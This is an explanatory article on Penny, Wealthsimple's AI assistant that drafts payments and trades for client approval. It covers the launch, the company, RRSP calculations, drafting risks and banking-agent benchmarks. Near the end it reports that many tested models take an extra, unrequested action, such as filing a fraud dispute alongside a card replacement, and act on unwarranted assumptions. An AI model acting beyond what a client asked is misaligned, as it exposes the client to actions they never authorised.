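# Penny, the Wealthsimple AI assistant that prepares payments and trades

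## What Wealthsimple announced

Penny is an AI assistant in the app of Wealthsimple, a Canadian financial company based in Toronto. Wealthsimple announced it on 5 November 2026. A client asks for something in ordinary language, such as a breakdown of last month's spending or a payment to a contractor, and Penny answers the question or fills in the payment, transfer or trade. No money moves unless the client approves the draft. About a week earlier, most of Canada's large banks had moved to block other companies' AI agents from their customers' accounts, and several news reports discussed the two events together.

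Assistants like Penny generally run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict, piece by piece, what text comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A language model produces only text, so developers have to connect it to other software before it can look up a bank balance or fill in a transfer form. Wealthsimple doesn't name a model in its press release's passage on Penny, but it is safe to infer that there is one, since it is hard to see what else could interpret "max out my RRSP by March" as an instruction.

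An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions through other software as well as answer in text. An autonomous agent receives a goal and carries out the whole job, including the final step, without asking for approval. Chouiekh (2026), in *Wealthsimple launches AI assistant as Canada's big banks block third-party agents*, wrote that Penny differs from autonomous agents such as Meta's Muse because it cannot roam the internet, does not require clients to share their banking passwords, and needs the client's approval before anything happens. "We're not talking about autonomous action," Jordan Deutsch, Wealthsimple's director of software development, told Chouiekh. TechNX's *Wealthsimple introduces AI-powered financial assistant Penny* calls Penny both an "assistant" and an "agent". Both words fit, since filling in a transfer is a kind of action, even though the client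 has to approve the final step.

### The event

Wealthsimple presented Penny at Massey Hall, a Toronto concert hall, during *Something Good Is Going to Happen*, the fourth in a series of product showcases. The company says more than 700,000 Canadians registered for the livestream. Beforehand, it had advertised "a new way to talk to your money" on its event page without naming the product.

Eleven other releases came with it. Blake (2026), in *Wealthsimple Unveils Penny AI, 12 New Features*, sorted all twelve by the date on which clients could expect them. (Dollar amounts here and below are Canadian.)

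| Timing | Releases |
|---|---|
| Available on 5 November | Wealthsimple Pay, for instant transfers of up to $100,000 to other clients; faster mobile trading; commission-free options on Canadian stocks; direct indexing (owning an index's shares individually) in existing accounts |
| Late November 2026 | Wealthsimple Pro, a suite for active traders; perpetual futures, which let a trader bet on a price with leverage and no expiry date; CADD, a digital token with Canadian dollars behind it |
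| End of 2026 | Temporary virtual cards |
| Early 2027 | A business credit card; connections to ChatGPT and Claude; a rebuilt app |
| Not yet announced | Penny |

Most of these announcements have little to do with AI. The exceptions are Penny, the virtual cards, and the planned connections to ChatGPT and Claude. Clients can set an expiry date and spending limit for each virtual card, which Wealthsimple suggests will make payments by AI agents safer.

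### What Penny is meant to do

IT Business Net's *Wealthsimple Announces AI Assistant, Penny, and 11 More Releases at Wealthsimple Presents* (2026) reproduces the company's press release, which is the fullest public list of Penny's tasks. For everyday tasks, Penny is to help with e-Transfers and wires, report on spending, flag duplicate credit card charges, manage expenses and pay invoices. Canadians usually send each other money by Interac e-Transfer. The sender needs only the recipient's email address or phone number, and the Interac network links the two accounts. According to the release, many e-Transfers have a cap of around $3,000. A wire is a direct transfer between financial institutions, typically for larger sums.

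Penny is meant to help clients buy and sell stocks, exchange-traded funds (ETFs) and other assets in self-directed accounts, where the client chooses every trade. An ETF holds a basket of investments, and people trade its units on an exchange like company shares. Wealthsimple also sells managed investing, where the firm picks the portfolio, but its promise about trades concerns self-directed accounts.

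The release's main example is a request to "max out my RRSP by March". An RRSP, or registered retirement savings plan, lets savers deduct contributions from their taxable income now and pay tax when they withdraw the money. The law limits how much each person may contribute. March matters because contributions made in roughly the first 60 days of a year can still be deducted from the previous year's income. The client may therefore not know the sum they are asking Penny to contribute, and has only half stated the deadline. Wealthsimple says Penny will map out the steps, check accounts the client has linked from other institutions, set up recurring investments and adjust if the client's situation changes. This is much more than filling in a form, and the announcement describes it in less detail than any other part.

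The company says Penny doesn't complete any of these tasks until the client confirms it. The assistant can prepare an e-Transfer by finding the contact and entering the right amount, but hitting send is "an action that the user alone can take", Deutsch said in BNN Bloomberg's *Wealthsimple launches AI banking assistant that can help move money, place trades* (2026), a Canadian Press report. The press release, the interviews and the headlines agree on this point, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem because they all draw on Wealthsimple.

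Wealthsimple had another AI assistant, Willow, before Penny. According to a Wealthsimple help page as of June 2026, Willow guides clients through transfers, follows up on unfinished account openings and sometimes phones clients. It cannot complete transactions, and the page directs clients to the support team for any transfer or account change. Penny can prepare a transaction, which then needs only one approval to go through.

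### Whether clients had it by December

Wealthsimple's press release gives a date for the ChatGPT and Claude connections, the virtual cards and the business credit card, but not for Penny. Blake therefore listed the timing as not yet announced. The release's list of tasks is also mostly in the future tense ("will be able to"), whereas reporters wrote that Wealthsimple "is launching" Penny, which suggests it was already available.

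*Wealthsimple unveils AI assistant and major product expansion in latest showcase* (Scott, 2026), a report for the technology site BetaKit based partly on an interview with two Wealthsimple executives, does give a release window, saying Penny would be "broadly available by late 2026 or early 2027". The two accounts are compatible if the company was willing to give a reporter a rough window but not to publish one itself. "Broadly" also means that a smaller group of clients could get Penny earlier.

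By early December there was no public sign of the wider release. On 2 December the company-news page of Wealthsimple's newsroom listed a piece on the showcase, the quarterly results, a change to interest rates and an executive's testimony to Parliament about fraud, but nothing on Penny reaching clients. This is weak evidence, because the newsroom files product news separately and a company can switch on a feature without a press release. Still, clients in general probably did not yet have Penny a month after its "launch", so everything Wealthsimple has said about Penny's behaviour is best read as a description of how it is designed to work.

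The price is unknown too. The press release's passage on Penny mentions neither a fee nor a tier, but that does not mean Penny will be free. The plan does not seem to reserve it for wealthier clients, although Wealthsimple has a Premium status. TechNX reported that Penny would be available to all clients through the app, and Scott wrote of "any Wealthsimple user".

### The company behind it

A group of financial specialists and technology entrepreneurs founded Wealthsimple in 2014. It now offers chequing accounts, credit cards, a line of credit, managed investing, self-directed trading, cryptocurrency and tax filing, and in 2026 it added chequing accounts for businesses and for children. Penny works only within Wealthsimple's app, so it can prepare only the transactions that Wealthsimple offers.

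IT Business Net's *Wealthsimple Ends Q3 2026 with $169.2 Billion in Assets* (2026), another reposted company release, puts assets under administration at $169.2 billion at the end of September, up 68% in a year. These assets are clients' money and investments that Wealthsimple looks after. The company also says that one in four Canadians aged 18 to 40 uses at least one of its products.

In the same release, Wealthsimple reports 3.8 million clients, "excluding tax filers", near the top and says it serves "more than 4 million Canadians" in the standard description at the bottom. The larger number probably includes people who file a return with Wealthsimple's tax software but hold no account, though the company does not confirm this. There was a similar gap in July, when Wealthsimple reported 3.6 million clients and its standard description already gave the figure of more than 4 million. The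 smaller count is the relevant one for Penny, since people without an account have no money at Wealthsimple to move.

In late October, about a week before the showcase, Wealthsimple announced a $425 million financing that valued it at $13.8 billion. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Wealthsimple raises $425M in latest equity round, putting its valuation at $13.8B* (2026), GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led the round, and the other investors included Power Corporation of Canada and the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board. Of the total, $300 million was a primary offering, in which a company sells new shares and keeps the proceeds. The other $125 million was a secondary offering, which let employees sell shares they already held. Reports differ slightly on how final the deal was. The Canadian Press wrote that Wealthsimple had raised the money, whereas Quintet (2026), in *Wealthsimple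 Hits $13.8 Billion Valuation in Fresh Funding Round*, wrote that it had "agreed to raise up to" that amount.

Wealthsimple offers chequing accounts but does not appear to be a bank in the legal sense. In October 2022 the Bank of Canada approved it for a settlement account, which institutions use to pay one another directly. It was the first company that was neither a bank nor a credit union to get this approval. Nothing in its November 2026 quarterly release suggests that it has since become a bank, and it describes itself there as a "financial company" and a "financial innovator".

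Wealthsimple's app store listing offers up to $300,000 of coverage on eligible deposits from the Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation (CDIC), a federal body that repays depositors when a member institution fails. CDIC insures only money held at its members, but a non-member company can offer the coverage by placing its clients' cash with them. Partner institutions therefore presumably hold the insured deposits, though the quarterly release does not name them. CDIC's long-standing limit is $100,000 per depositor, per category, at each member, so a total of $300,000 would be consistent with deposits at three members. The listing is undated, and the total may have changed.

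### Why Wealthsimple built it

Deutsch's main argument is that most of the effort in a routine transaction goes into preparing it, and that software can do the preparation while the client still makes the decision. This is plausible for an invoice or a year-end RRSP contribution. It is less plausible for a simple stock trade, where there is little effort left for an assistant to remove. Wealthsimple announced on the same day that it had cut a mobile trade from eight steps to two and from 21 seconds to four.

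Deutsch also told Chouiekh that Canadians are already using AI agents, and that Wealthsimple wanted to offer a safe way to use them for financial transactions. On this argument, the alternative to Penny is clients giving their banking passwords to another company's agent. Sam Newman-Bremang, Wealthsimple's head of AI products, told Scott that Penny also gives the company its first chance to have something like a one-to-one conversation with its clients.

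Alongside these reasons, Wealthsimple cited a survey it commissioned from the polling firm Angus Reid, which asked more than 1,600 Canadians about the economy and their own finances. TechNX reported that 39% said they had less control over their money than a year earlier, as did 46% of millennials. Wealthsimple paid for the survey and used it to explain a product, so its choice of which findings to share calls for some caution. More importantly, the findings have little bearing on Penny. Vriti Panwar, a financial advisor at Wealthsimple, attributed the mood to the cost of living, rent and groceries, which leave little in a paycheque to plan with. An assistant might find a duplicate charge or a forgotten subscription, but it cannot lower rent. The published figures also do not show that people who feel they lack control want software to prepare their payments.

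Wealthsimple also has a commercial motive. Because the assistant prepares transactions only inside the Wealthsimple app, it becomes more useful as clients move more accounts there, which gives them a reason to do so. The company puts it differently. "Today, people can live their whole financial lives on Wealthsimple," its chief executive, Michael Katchen, told BetaKit when the company announced the financing, the week before the showcase.

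## How Penny answers questions about a client's money

Penny needs accurate information about a client's accounts before it can prepare a payment or a trade. Jordan Deutsch told TechNX that much of the power of an AI assistant lies in finding insights across a client's information and then letting the client act on them. Wealthsimple has not explained how Penny does this, but it has described the records and spending tools already in its app. Penny very likely uses these, since building a second set would serve little purpose.

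### From the question to the reply

Assistants of this kind usually work as follows, though Penny may differ in the details. Suppose a client asks, "How much did I spend on restaurants in November?" The language model was not trained on this client's transactions, so it has to look them up. Developers give it a list of tools, which are programs it can call, and describe what each one does and what information it needs. One tool might search transactions and another might return an account balance.

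The app sends the model the question, the list of tools and some standing instructions. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its fields. Here it might name the transaction search, with "restaurants" as the category and 1 to 30 November as the dates. Ordinary software, not the model, then checks the request, searches the database and passes the results back. In a sensible design, that software takes the client's identity from the login and ignores anything the model writes about it, so a mistake by the model could lead to a search of the wrong month but not of another client's records.

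If the search returns 23 transactions, the model can add them up in its own text or call a second tool to add them. It then writes the reply.

Adding with a short program is safer than having the language model add. A language model produces a sum by predicting the next piece of text. The best current models are very good at arithmetic, but this process doesn't guarantee a correct total. A short program follows the same procedure every time, and engineers can test it and fix a bug for everyone at once. Even a low error rate matters at Wealthsimple's size. If a million of its clients each asked one question a month and Penny got one in a thousand wrong, 1,000 clients a month would receive a wrong answer.

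The case for code is even stronger for tax rules, because they change. The most new RRSP room a person can get is $33,810 for 2026, up from $32,490 for 2025, according to *2026 RRSP contribution limit*, a guide from the investment company Fidelity. A model that learned mostly from older text might give last year's number and sound just as sure of it. Penny cannot check a government website because it has no access to the open internet, so Wealthsimple has to supply the figure. The simplest way is a calculator that its staff update once a year.

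Code does not help if the model gives it the wrong inputs. The model still has to decide whether a coffee shop is a restaurant and whether to subtract a refund. These mistakes are harder to notice than bad arithmetic because the client gets a correct total of the wrong transactions. Listing the counted transactions in the reply would make such mistakes easier to catch.

### Spending, duplicate charges and savings

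The simplest use Wealthsimple names for Penny is answering questions about spending. Clients could already answer many of these in the app without a language model. In May 2026, Wealthsimple launched Spend Insights, which shows a client's credit card and chequing transactions in real time and sorts them by category (Wealthsimple, 2026). A client needs a Wealthsimple chequing account or credit card to use it, and Wealthsimple says the data goes back only to January 2025. If Penny uses the same data, it cannot compare this December's spending with December 2024's.

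Wealthsimple has also changed what it counts as spending since the launch. At first, Spend Insights left out e-Transfers, wires and payments to other Wealthsimple clients. In July the company began to count e-Transfers automatically, according to *Wealthsimple's Spend Tracking Just Got A Big Update* (iPhone in Canada, 2026). For a client who pays $1,800 in rent by e-Transfer, this adds $1,800 to the monthly total even if they spend no more than before. Unless the update also covered earlier transfers, Penny could wrongly tell this client that they spent more in the fall than in the spring.

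Spending categories are another source of error. Wealthsimple assigns them automatically and lets clients correct them. Scotiabank's *How does Scotia Smart Money assign merchants and transactions to spend categories?* explains that the bank's tool typically takes the category from the card network, so a purchase at Walmart may count as groceries even if the customer bought things for the house. A language model that reads the same label can't determine what the customer bought either. But clients can correct it in plain words, which is easier than editing transactions one at a time.

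Software can look for duplicate card charges by searching for two charges from one merchant, for the same amount, a short time apart. But this search can flag two legitimate bus fares, and it can miss real duplicates that don't fit the pattern. PocketSmith, in *Duplicate transactions in accounts with a bank feed*, says its budgeting software most often misses duplicates because the dates differ, usually on pending transactions. Its problem is slightly different, because its duplicates occur when a bank's data feed delivers one transaction twice. Wealthsimple has first-hand records for its own card and should see less of this, but it still has to choose how readily Penny flags a charge. A false alarm takes the client a minute to deal with, while a missed duplicate costs them the whole charge, so it makes sense for Penny to flag too many.

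Penny's help with possible savings also overlaps with Spend Insights. In May, Wealthsimple promised that Spend Insights would point out spare cash to invest and subscriptions the client no longer uses, and marked the whole product "available now". However, iPhone in Canada's *Wealthsimple Unveils New Banking for Families and Businesses* reported that only a basic form was live and that those two features would follow in the fall. Penny may partly be a new way of delivering them.

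Card records show that a client pays for a streaming service, but not whether they watch it. Software that looks only at payments therefore has to guess which subscriptions are unused, whereas an assistant can ask the client. How much cash a client can spare is also uncertain, because it depends on bills that have not arrived yet. Wealthsimple has an interest in how that question is answered, since it earns money when clients invest.

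If Penny raises such things before the client asks, it will do more than earlier virtual assistants. J.D. Power, a market research firm, found in its 2025 study of Canadian wealth management apps that even the most sophisticated ones handled routine requests but made no suggestions of their own.

Wealthsimple has not said whether Penny will answer a couple's question, such as "How much did we spend on groceries?", from one person's accounts or from both. Wealthsimple launched Households alongside Spend Insights to give clients who live at the same address a shared view of their finances. Each member chooses which accounts to share, and the view can include debts and accounts held elsewhere.

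The company's descriptions leave unclear what a partner may see. Wealthsimple's *A financial home for your actual home* says that the other member can see the balances of shared accounts but not their transaction history. Its help page for Spend Insights says that a partner can still see a transaction that the client hides in a shared account. Perhaps the first statement concerns the account pages and the second the spending view. Penny needs one clear rule, because a client can ask it what their partner bought last Tuesday. The software that fetches the records should enforce that rule, so that enforcement does not depend on the model's judgment.

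### An RRSP example

The Canadian Press report carried by BNN Bloomberg describes Penny as "giving advice" on questions such as how to maximize RRSP contributions. Whether this counts as advice in the regulatory sense is a separate matter, but it is a step up from Willow, which, Wealthsimple says, cannot provide detailed financial advice. The calculation itself is short:

*Room left = the lower of 18% of last year's earned income and the annual maximum, minus any pension adjustment, plus unused room from earlier years, minus contributions already made*

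The pension adjustment reduces the room of people who are building up a pension at work.

A client might ask Penny in mid-December 2026 how much more they can put into their RRSP for the year. They earned $80,000 in 2025 and have no workplace pension. Their new room for 2026 is 18% of that income, or $14,400, which is below the $33,810 maximum. They also have $6,000 of unused room from earlier years, which brings the total to $20,400. They have put $5,000 into a Wealthsimple RRSP since the 2026 contribution period began in March, so they have $15,400 left.

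A few lines of code can do this reliably, but most of the inputs are not in a client's bank records. Paycheques usually arrive after tax, so deposits do not show earned income, and unused room depends on years of past tax returns. The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), the federal tax authority, works out each person's limit and reports it on their notice of assessment. Wealthsimple tells clients that it does not track their contribution room and recommends checking with the CRA. But it also says that clients who file their taxes with its software can see their unused room in the app. Penny might already have the number for those clients, but it would have to ask everyone else.

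Wealthsimple tracks contributions to its own RRSPs, and its tracker handles some details that a person could easily get wrong. It counts an employer's matching contributions and money the client puts into a spouse's plan. It does not subtract withdrawals, so a client who puts in $5,000 and takes out $2,000 has still contributed $5,000. Penny would do better to use the tracker's total than to calculate one from a list of deposits.

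### Contributions that Penny cannot see

Suppose the same client also paid $900 a month into an RRSP at another bank from March to December, for another $9,000 in total. Their remaining room is $6,400, but Wealthsimple's tracker covers only its own accounts, so a calculation from its records still gives $15,400, even with correct arithmetic. If the client contributes that amount, they go $9,000 over the limit.

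The direct penalty in this case is fairly small, at $70 for December. According to Fidelity's guide, it is 1% a month on the excess beyond a lifetime buffer of $2,000, which here is $7,000. Wealthsimple's help page on over-contributions doesn't mention the buffer, so an assistant that relied on that page alone would say $90. On 1 January the client gets new room based on their 2026 income, and if they earned about the same as the year before, that room will cover the excess. The same mistake in April would have cost $70 a month through December, or $630.

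The tax deduction is a bigger disappointment. The client contributed $29,400 but can deduct only $20,400 from their 2026 income. At a tax rate of about 30% on the last dollars they earn, their refund is roughly $2,700 less than they expected. They can usually deduct the remaining $9,000 in a later year, so most of that money is delayed rather than lost. The delay would still matter to someone who had planned to spend the refund.

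The deduction would fall short in the same way if the client contributed in January or February 2027, before the 1 March deadline, but they would probably avoid the penalty because of the new year's contribution room.

A client who wants the CRA to waive the penalty has to write a letter showing that the excess contribution was an honest mistake and that they are taking steps to withdraw it. To withdraw the money without withholding tax, they must first send the CRA three paper copies of a form, according to Wealthsimple.

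Penny might avoid the error if it could see the client's account at the other bank. Wealthsimple's press release says Penny will check accounts the client has linked from other institutions, but Deutsch told Chouiekh that Penny cannot independently access accounts elsewhere. Both statements can be true if Penny reads data that Wealthsimple has already collected through a link and never logs in to another institution itself. Penny therefore probably does read linked accounts, but the company has not said which data Penny gets from them.

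Wealthsimple says that when a client links an outside account to the app's net worth page, the link pulls in the balance. The balance alone doesn't show how much the client contributed. If an outside RRSP grew from $40,000 to $49,000, the client may have contributed $9,000, or the investments may have gained 22.5%. The client may also have moved money in from another RRSP, which does not count as a contribution.

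The balance may also be out of date. Wealthsimple warns that outside balances may not update automatically, because Canada does not yet support open banking, and that clients may have to refresh them by hand. It also says that an account linked through the net worth page may not appear on the transfers page, and suggests linking it again there. Penny may therefore not have everything the client has linked.

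Some links to outside accounts may provide transactions as well as a balance, which would let Penny find the contributions directly. Wealthsimple says it mostly uses its own software to collect this information, and sometimes uses Flinks or Plaid, two companies that connect financial accounts. If the client pays the other bank from a Wealthsimple chequing account, Wealthsimple's own records also include the ten payments of $900. A language model could flag them and prompt the client to explain them, which the existing RRSP tracker does not do. But if an employer deducts the contributions from the client's pay, they never reach the chequing account.

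The CRA's figures can be incomplete in the first months of a year. RBC Wealth Management warns in *RSP and TFSA Contribution Room* that the CRA may not have recorded the previous year's transactions by then, and that people may need to account for recent contributions themselves until about April. A client who asks Penny to "max out my RRSP by March" is therefore likely to ask when the official number is least complete.

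An easy fix, and the best one, is for Penny to ask before giving a figure whether the client has contributed anywhere else since March, and to say that the figure depends on the answer. Wealthsimple has not said whether Penny will do this. Asking would help with other accounts too, because the company's trackers for tax-free savings accounts and first home savings accounts also leave out contributions made elsewhere.

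### How accurate language models are on money questions

Wealthsimple does not appear to have published any test of Penny's answers, so the available evidence comes from other systems. In 2025 Column Tax, an American tax software company, released TaxCalcBench, which tests how well language models calculate US federal tax returns. Its 51 cases are simplified and supply all the information the model needs. None of the models tested, which included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, got as many as a third of the returns right. They misused tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged whether taxpayers were eligible for benefits.

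The score is weak evidence about Penny, because models have improved a lot since the test and a full tax return has many more places to go wrong than a single RRSP calculation. The kinds of error are more informative. The models failed even though they had every fact they needed, so access to a client's real records would not have helped. A tested tax calculator would have prevented many of the mistakes. In the RRSP example, by contrast, the calculation is sound but a fact is missing.

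Investment questions are harder to score because there is no single correct portfolio. Tangerine, an online bank, cites a 2025 study in which language models put about 93% of simulated portfolios into US stocks, compared with 59% in a global benchmark. Tangerine blames training data that comes mostly from the United States. It promotes its human advisors on the same page, so it has a reason to stress the weaknesses of chatbots, but a gap of 34 percentage points is large. Access to real account records would not necessarily close the gap. Penny could use them to see what a client owns, and perhaps that the client already holds too many US stocks, but it could not learn from them what the client ought to own.

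Client satisfaction is a poor substitute for tests like these. J.D. Power found that self-directed investors who used a virtual assistant rated their app 29 points higher, on a 1,000-point scale, than those whose app had none. People can judge whether an assistant is quick and pleasant, but they often can't tell whether its answer is right. The client who was told they had $15,400 of RRSP room would have had no reason to complain until tax season.

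## How a request becomes a payment or trade ready to approve

If Penny makes a mistake when filling in a payment or trade, a single approval from the client carries it out, whereas a wrong RRSP figure does no harm until the client acts on it.

Wealthsimple has not published how Penny builds a draft. The closest public account comes from Ryt Bank, a Malaysian digital bank whose customers can make payments by typing a request into a chat. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model extracts the recipient's name, their bank, an account or phone number, the amount and a reference from the customer's message. Ordinary software checks these details, and the customer sees a summary that they can approve, decline or edit. Penny probably works in a similar way, since any payment needs much the same information.

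### A payment step by step

Suppose a client types "send Sam $240 for the hydro bill" ("hydro" is what many Canadians call electricity). The model first has to identify the task. The client likely wants to send an e-Transfer to Sam, perhaps a roommate who pays the electricity company for both of them. But because the message mentions a bill, a model could prepare a payment to the electricity company instead. Ryt Bank's system sorts every message into one of six categories and asks the customer when the meaning is unclear. That would not settle this case, because its payment category covers both transfers to people and bill payments.

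A tool call then searches the client's contacts for "Sam". If it returns a roommate and a plumber, the assistant should ask which one the client means. It could instead pick whichever Sam the client paid last, but because that guess would usually be right, the occasional wrong one would be easier to miss. Designers do face some pressure to avoid questions. Chua and colleagues estimate that an ordinary bank transfer takes 30 to 45 seconds, so one or two questions could use up most of the time the assistant saves.

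Interac provides a partial check against paying the wrong Sam. Recipients can register for Autodeposit, which puts incoming transfers straight into their account. The sender then sees the recipient's legal name as well as the name saved in their contacts, according to *Autodeposit FAQs*, a credit union's help page. The legal name would reveal that an old or mistyped email address belongs to a stranger. But the check works only if the recipient uses Autodeposit and Penny's draft displays the legal name.

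The next field is the account the money comes from. A client might have a personal chequing account, a joint one and a business one, each with enough money for the payment. Paying a roommate from the business account would put a personal expense in the company's books, and paying from the joint account would spend a partner's money. The obvious remedy is to use a default account that the client has chosen and show its name in the draft.

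The amount is easy here because the model only has to copy it. "Send Sam my half of the hydro bill" is harder, since the model has to find the bill and work out whether $240 is the whole or the half. Ryt Bank's software rejects an amount of zero, but a check like that would accept a mistaken $480 when the correct amount is $240. A better check would compare the draft with the client's message. If the amount doesn't appear there, the assistant should show how it got the amount.

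Ordinary software can then check the balance and the limits, which takes no interpretation. Wealthsimple's e-Transfer limit is $25,000 a day, as iPhone in Canada's *Wealthsimple Now Offers $25,000 Daily Interac e-Transfers* (2026) reported, so it would not stop a $2,400 draft that should have been $240. The balance check can also miss upcoming bills. If the account holds $300 and a $90 phone bill is due tomorrow, the payment to Sam goes through and the phone bill doesn't. Penny might be able to warn the client because it can look at past bills, whereas a payment form usually shows only the current balance.

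A client may request a duplicate payment because they forgot paying Sam by hand on Tuesday, or because the app froze the first time they asked. The software may also send one instruction twice after a lost connection. Engineers usually prevent this last error by giving each draft a unique number and blocking the same number from being executed twice. Two separate drafts for the same bill have different numbers, so to catch those the software has to search for recent payments to Sam and mention any that match.

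Finally, the software saves the completed fields as a draft and shows them to the client. When the client approves, the software should execute the payment or trade exactly as saved. If the model rewrote the payment after approval, it could change something the client had already checked. Executing the saved draft doesn't ensure that clients notice a wrong name or amount on the screen.

### A trade step by step

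A trade needs a security, a direction (buy or sell), a quantity, an account and an order type. Names often cause mistakes in identifying the security. In March 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended trading in a small company called Zoom Technologies, partly because investors had confused it with the video-call company Zoom. Many Canadian companies are listed in both Toronto and New York, so an assistant that finds the right company can still choose the wrong listing and add a currency conversion.

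Buying and selling are hard to confuse when the client uses those words, but a request like "Get me out of half my bank stocks" is less clear. The client may want to sell half of each holding, or sell some holdings completely until half the value is gone. These two choices can have quite different tax results.

A small misreading can cost the most when it involves the quantity. A client who writes "buy 1,000 of" a stock may mean dollars or shares, and the difference in value between the two orders grows with the share price.

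| Share price | "$1,000 of" the share | 1,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 200 shares for $1,000 | $5,000 |
| $50 | 20 shares for $1,000 | $50,000 |
| $200 | 5 shares for $1,000 | $200,000 |

A balance check would stop the $50,000 order if the client had $8,000 in the account, but not if they had just sold a condo and had $90,000 there. A sensible rule is for every draft to show both the number of shares and the total cost, and for the assistant to ask which one the client meant when the request could mean either.

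The choice of account matters more for a trade than for a payment because the accounts have different tax rules. Gains are tax-free in a tax-free savings account but can be taxed in an ordinary investment account. If the RRSP is short of cash, moving money into it to pay for the trade counts as a contribution, so the limits discussed earlier apply, including the fact that Penny cannot see part of the client's history.

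The last field is the order type. A market order buys or sells right away at the best prices available. A limit order sets the worst price the client will accept and may not go through.

Suppose a rarely traded share has 300 shares on offer at $50, another 300 at $50.40 and 400 at $51. A market order for 20 shares costs $1,000. A market order for 1,000 shares buys all three batches and costs $50,520, which is $520 more than it would at the quoted price of $50. With a limit of $50.10, the client would get the first 300 shares and wait for the rest. A market order is a reasonable default for a small order in a heavily traded ETF, where the difference is usually trivial, but a poor one for large orders and obscure shares.

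The delay between drafting and approval gives the price more time to move. Suppose Penny prepares a market order for 20 shares in the morning, when the price is $50, and the client approves it that evening after the market has closed. The order will normally wait until the next opening. If the price has risen to $56 by then, the client pays $1,120 instead of $1,000. Trade drafts should therefore expire quickly, or at least update the price before the client approves. Wealthsimple has not said how long Penny's drafts will last.

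### Which mistakes the client can undo

The client can edit or discard a draft at no cost. After approval, it depends on what kind of transaction it was.

| Transaction | Before it completes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| e-Transfer to someone with Autodeposit | Undo during a short countdown | Ask the recipient to return the money |
| e-Transfer to someone without Autodeposit | Undo during the countdown, or cancel until the recipient deposits it | Ask the recipient |
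| Wire | Ask the institution to stop it, if it has not gone out | The institution can request the money back, but usually needs the recipient's consent |
| Wealthsimple Pay | Probably no time to cancel | Ask the recipient or Wealthsimple |
| Trade | Cancel whatever part has not gone through | Make the opposite trade at the current price |

The countdown is Wealthsimple's own addition. According to the company, a client who taps "Undo" before it ends gets the money back immediately. This suits an assistant because people often notice a mistake just after they confirm it. But Wealthsimple also lets clients send without the countdown and says it is working on a "Send Now" button to skip it. According to another Wealthsimple help page, clients can cancel a scheduled e-Transfer until 5:30 a.m. on the scheduled day, so scheduling a large payment for the next day gives them more time to cancel.

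A sender can cancel an Interac e-Transfer until the recipient accepts the money, unless the recipient uses Autodeposit. Scotiabank's *Cancel Interac e-Transfer transactions* says the sender cannot cancel a transfer to an Autodeposit recipient, even though it can take up to 30 minutes to arrive. Autodeposit does, however, give the sender a legal name to check before sending.

More money can be at risk with Wealthsimple Pay, which instantly transfers up to $100,000 to other clients. Blake, reporting the launch, mentions no countdown. Because both accounts are at Wealthsimple, the company could in principle freeze or return the money more easily than if it had gone to another bank. But it has not said it would, and the recipient may already have moved the money.

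If Sam is also a Wealthsimple client, Penny could prepare the $240 payment using either an instant or a slower method. Penny may also fill in the payment method, which determines how easily the client can recover from errors in the other fields. An instant payment is fine for a roommate the client has paid every month for two years, but the slower method is better for sending a large sum to a new recipient.

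Canada's Real-Time Rail, a national system that moves money between institutions in seconds, opened on 9 November with eight participants, including Wealthsimple. The company plans to offer clients instant payments through it in 2027, according to *Wealthsimple Joins Canada’s Real-Time Rail as Instant Payments Go Live* (Quintet, 2026). Payments on systems like this are generally final, so a mistaken payment to someone at another institution will be as hard to recover as one sent through Wealthsimple Pay.

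After a trade executes, the client can always reverse the position, but they can't undo the price they traded at. Suppose the client who meant to buy $1,000 of the rarely traded share got 1,000 shares for $50,520. If they sell immediately at an average of $49.50, they lose $1,020, which is more than they intended to invest. Selling by mistake can be worse, because a client who sells a share that has risen for ten years in a taxable account owes tax on the gain even if they buy it back a minute later.

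### How reliably models complete banking tasks

Researchers have tested language models on whole banking tasks since early 2026. The best-known series of tests is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), from the AI company Sierra. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had one model play a customer and another play the agent, which had tools and a set of company rules. They scored the agent by comparing the final database with the correct result. Because a company needs its agent to work every time, they also measured how often the agent succeeded in every one of several attempts at the same task. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks. On the retail tasks, it succeeded in all eight attempts less than 25% of the time.

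The banking version is much harder. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, wrote 97 tasks for a fictional bank, such as disputing a charge or replacing a card. The rules are scattered across 698 documents, and the agent has to find the relevant ones. A typical task requires about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls. Scores have roughly doubled since the test came out in March:

- The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. No model completed more than 13.4% on all four attempts.
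- GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% on one attempt and 20.6% on all four, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026).
- The top score is now 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max, in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which does not report repeated attempts.

The setups differ somewhat, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best score was only 39.7%. The largest of the four groups of failures they describe, about 23% of the total, came from unwarranted assumptions and inefficient searching. In one task the customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and many models assume that this means credit cards. Choosing a Sam without asking is the same kind of error. In another task the customer wants to dispute a charge and raise their credit limit, but the bank refuses increases while a dispute is open.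 Many models handled the requests in the order given, so they failed the second.

Sierra also found that many models do what the customer asked and then take an extra action, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement. In an app like Wealthsimple's, the extra action would appear as a second draft the client didn't request.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a newer test, comes closer to the work of preparing payments. It gave four recent models 50 tasks at two simulated banks, such as settling a loan or dividing money among business partners. Each model attempted each task eight times. In half the tasks, the model received complete instructions at the start, and in the other half it worked with a simulated colleague who supplied information, approved actions and sometimes changed the instructions.

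| Model | Complete assignment: average success | Complete assignment: all eight attempts | With a colleague: average success | With a colleague: all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 32% | 42.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 24% | 44% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34% | 4% | 36.5% | 0% |

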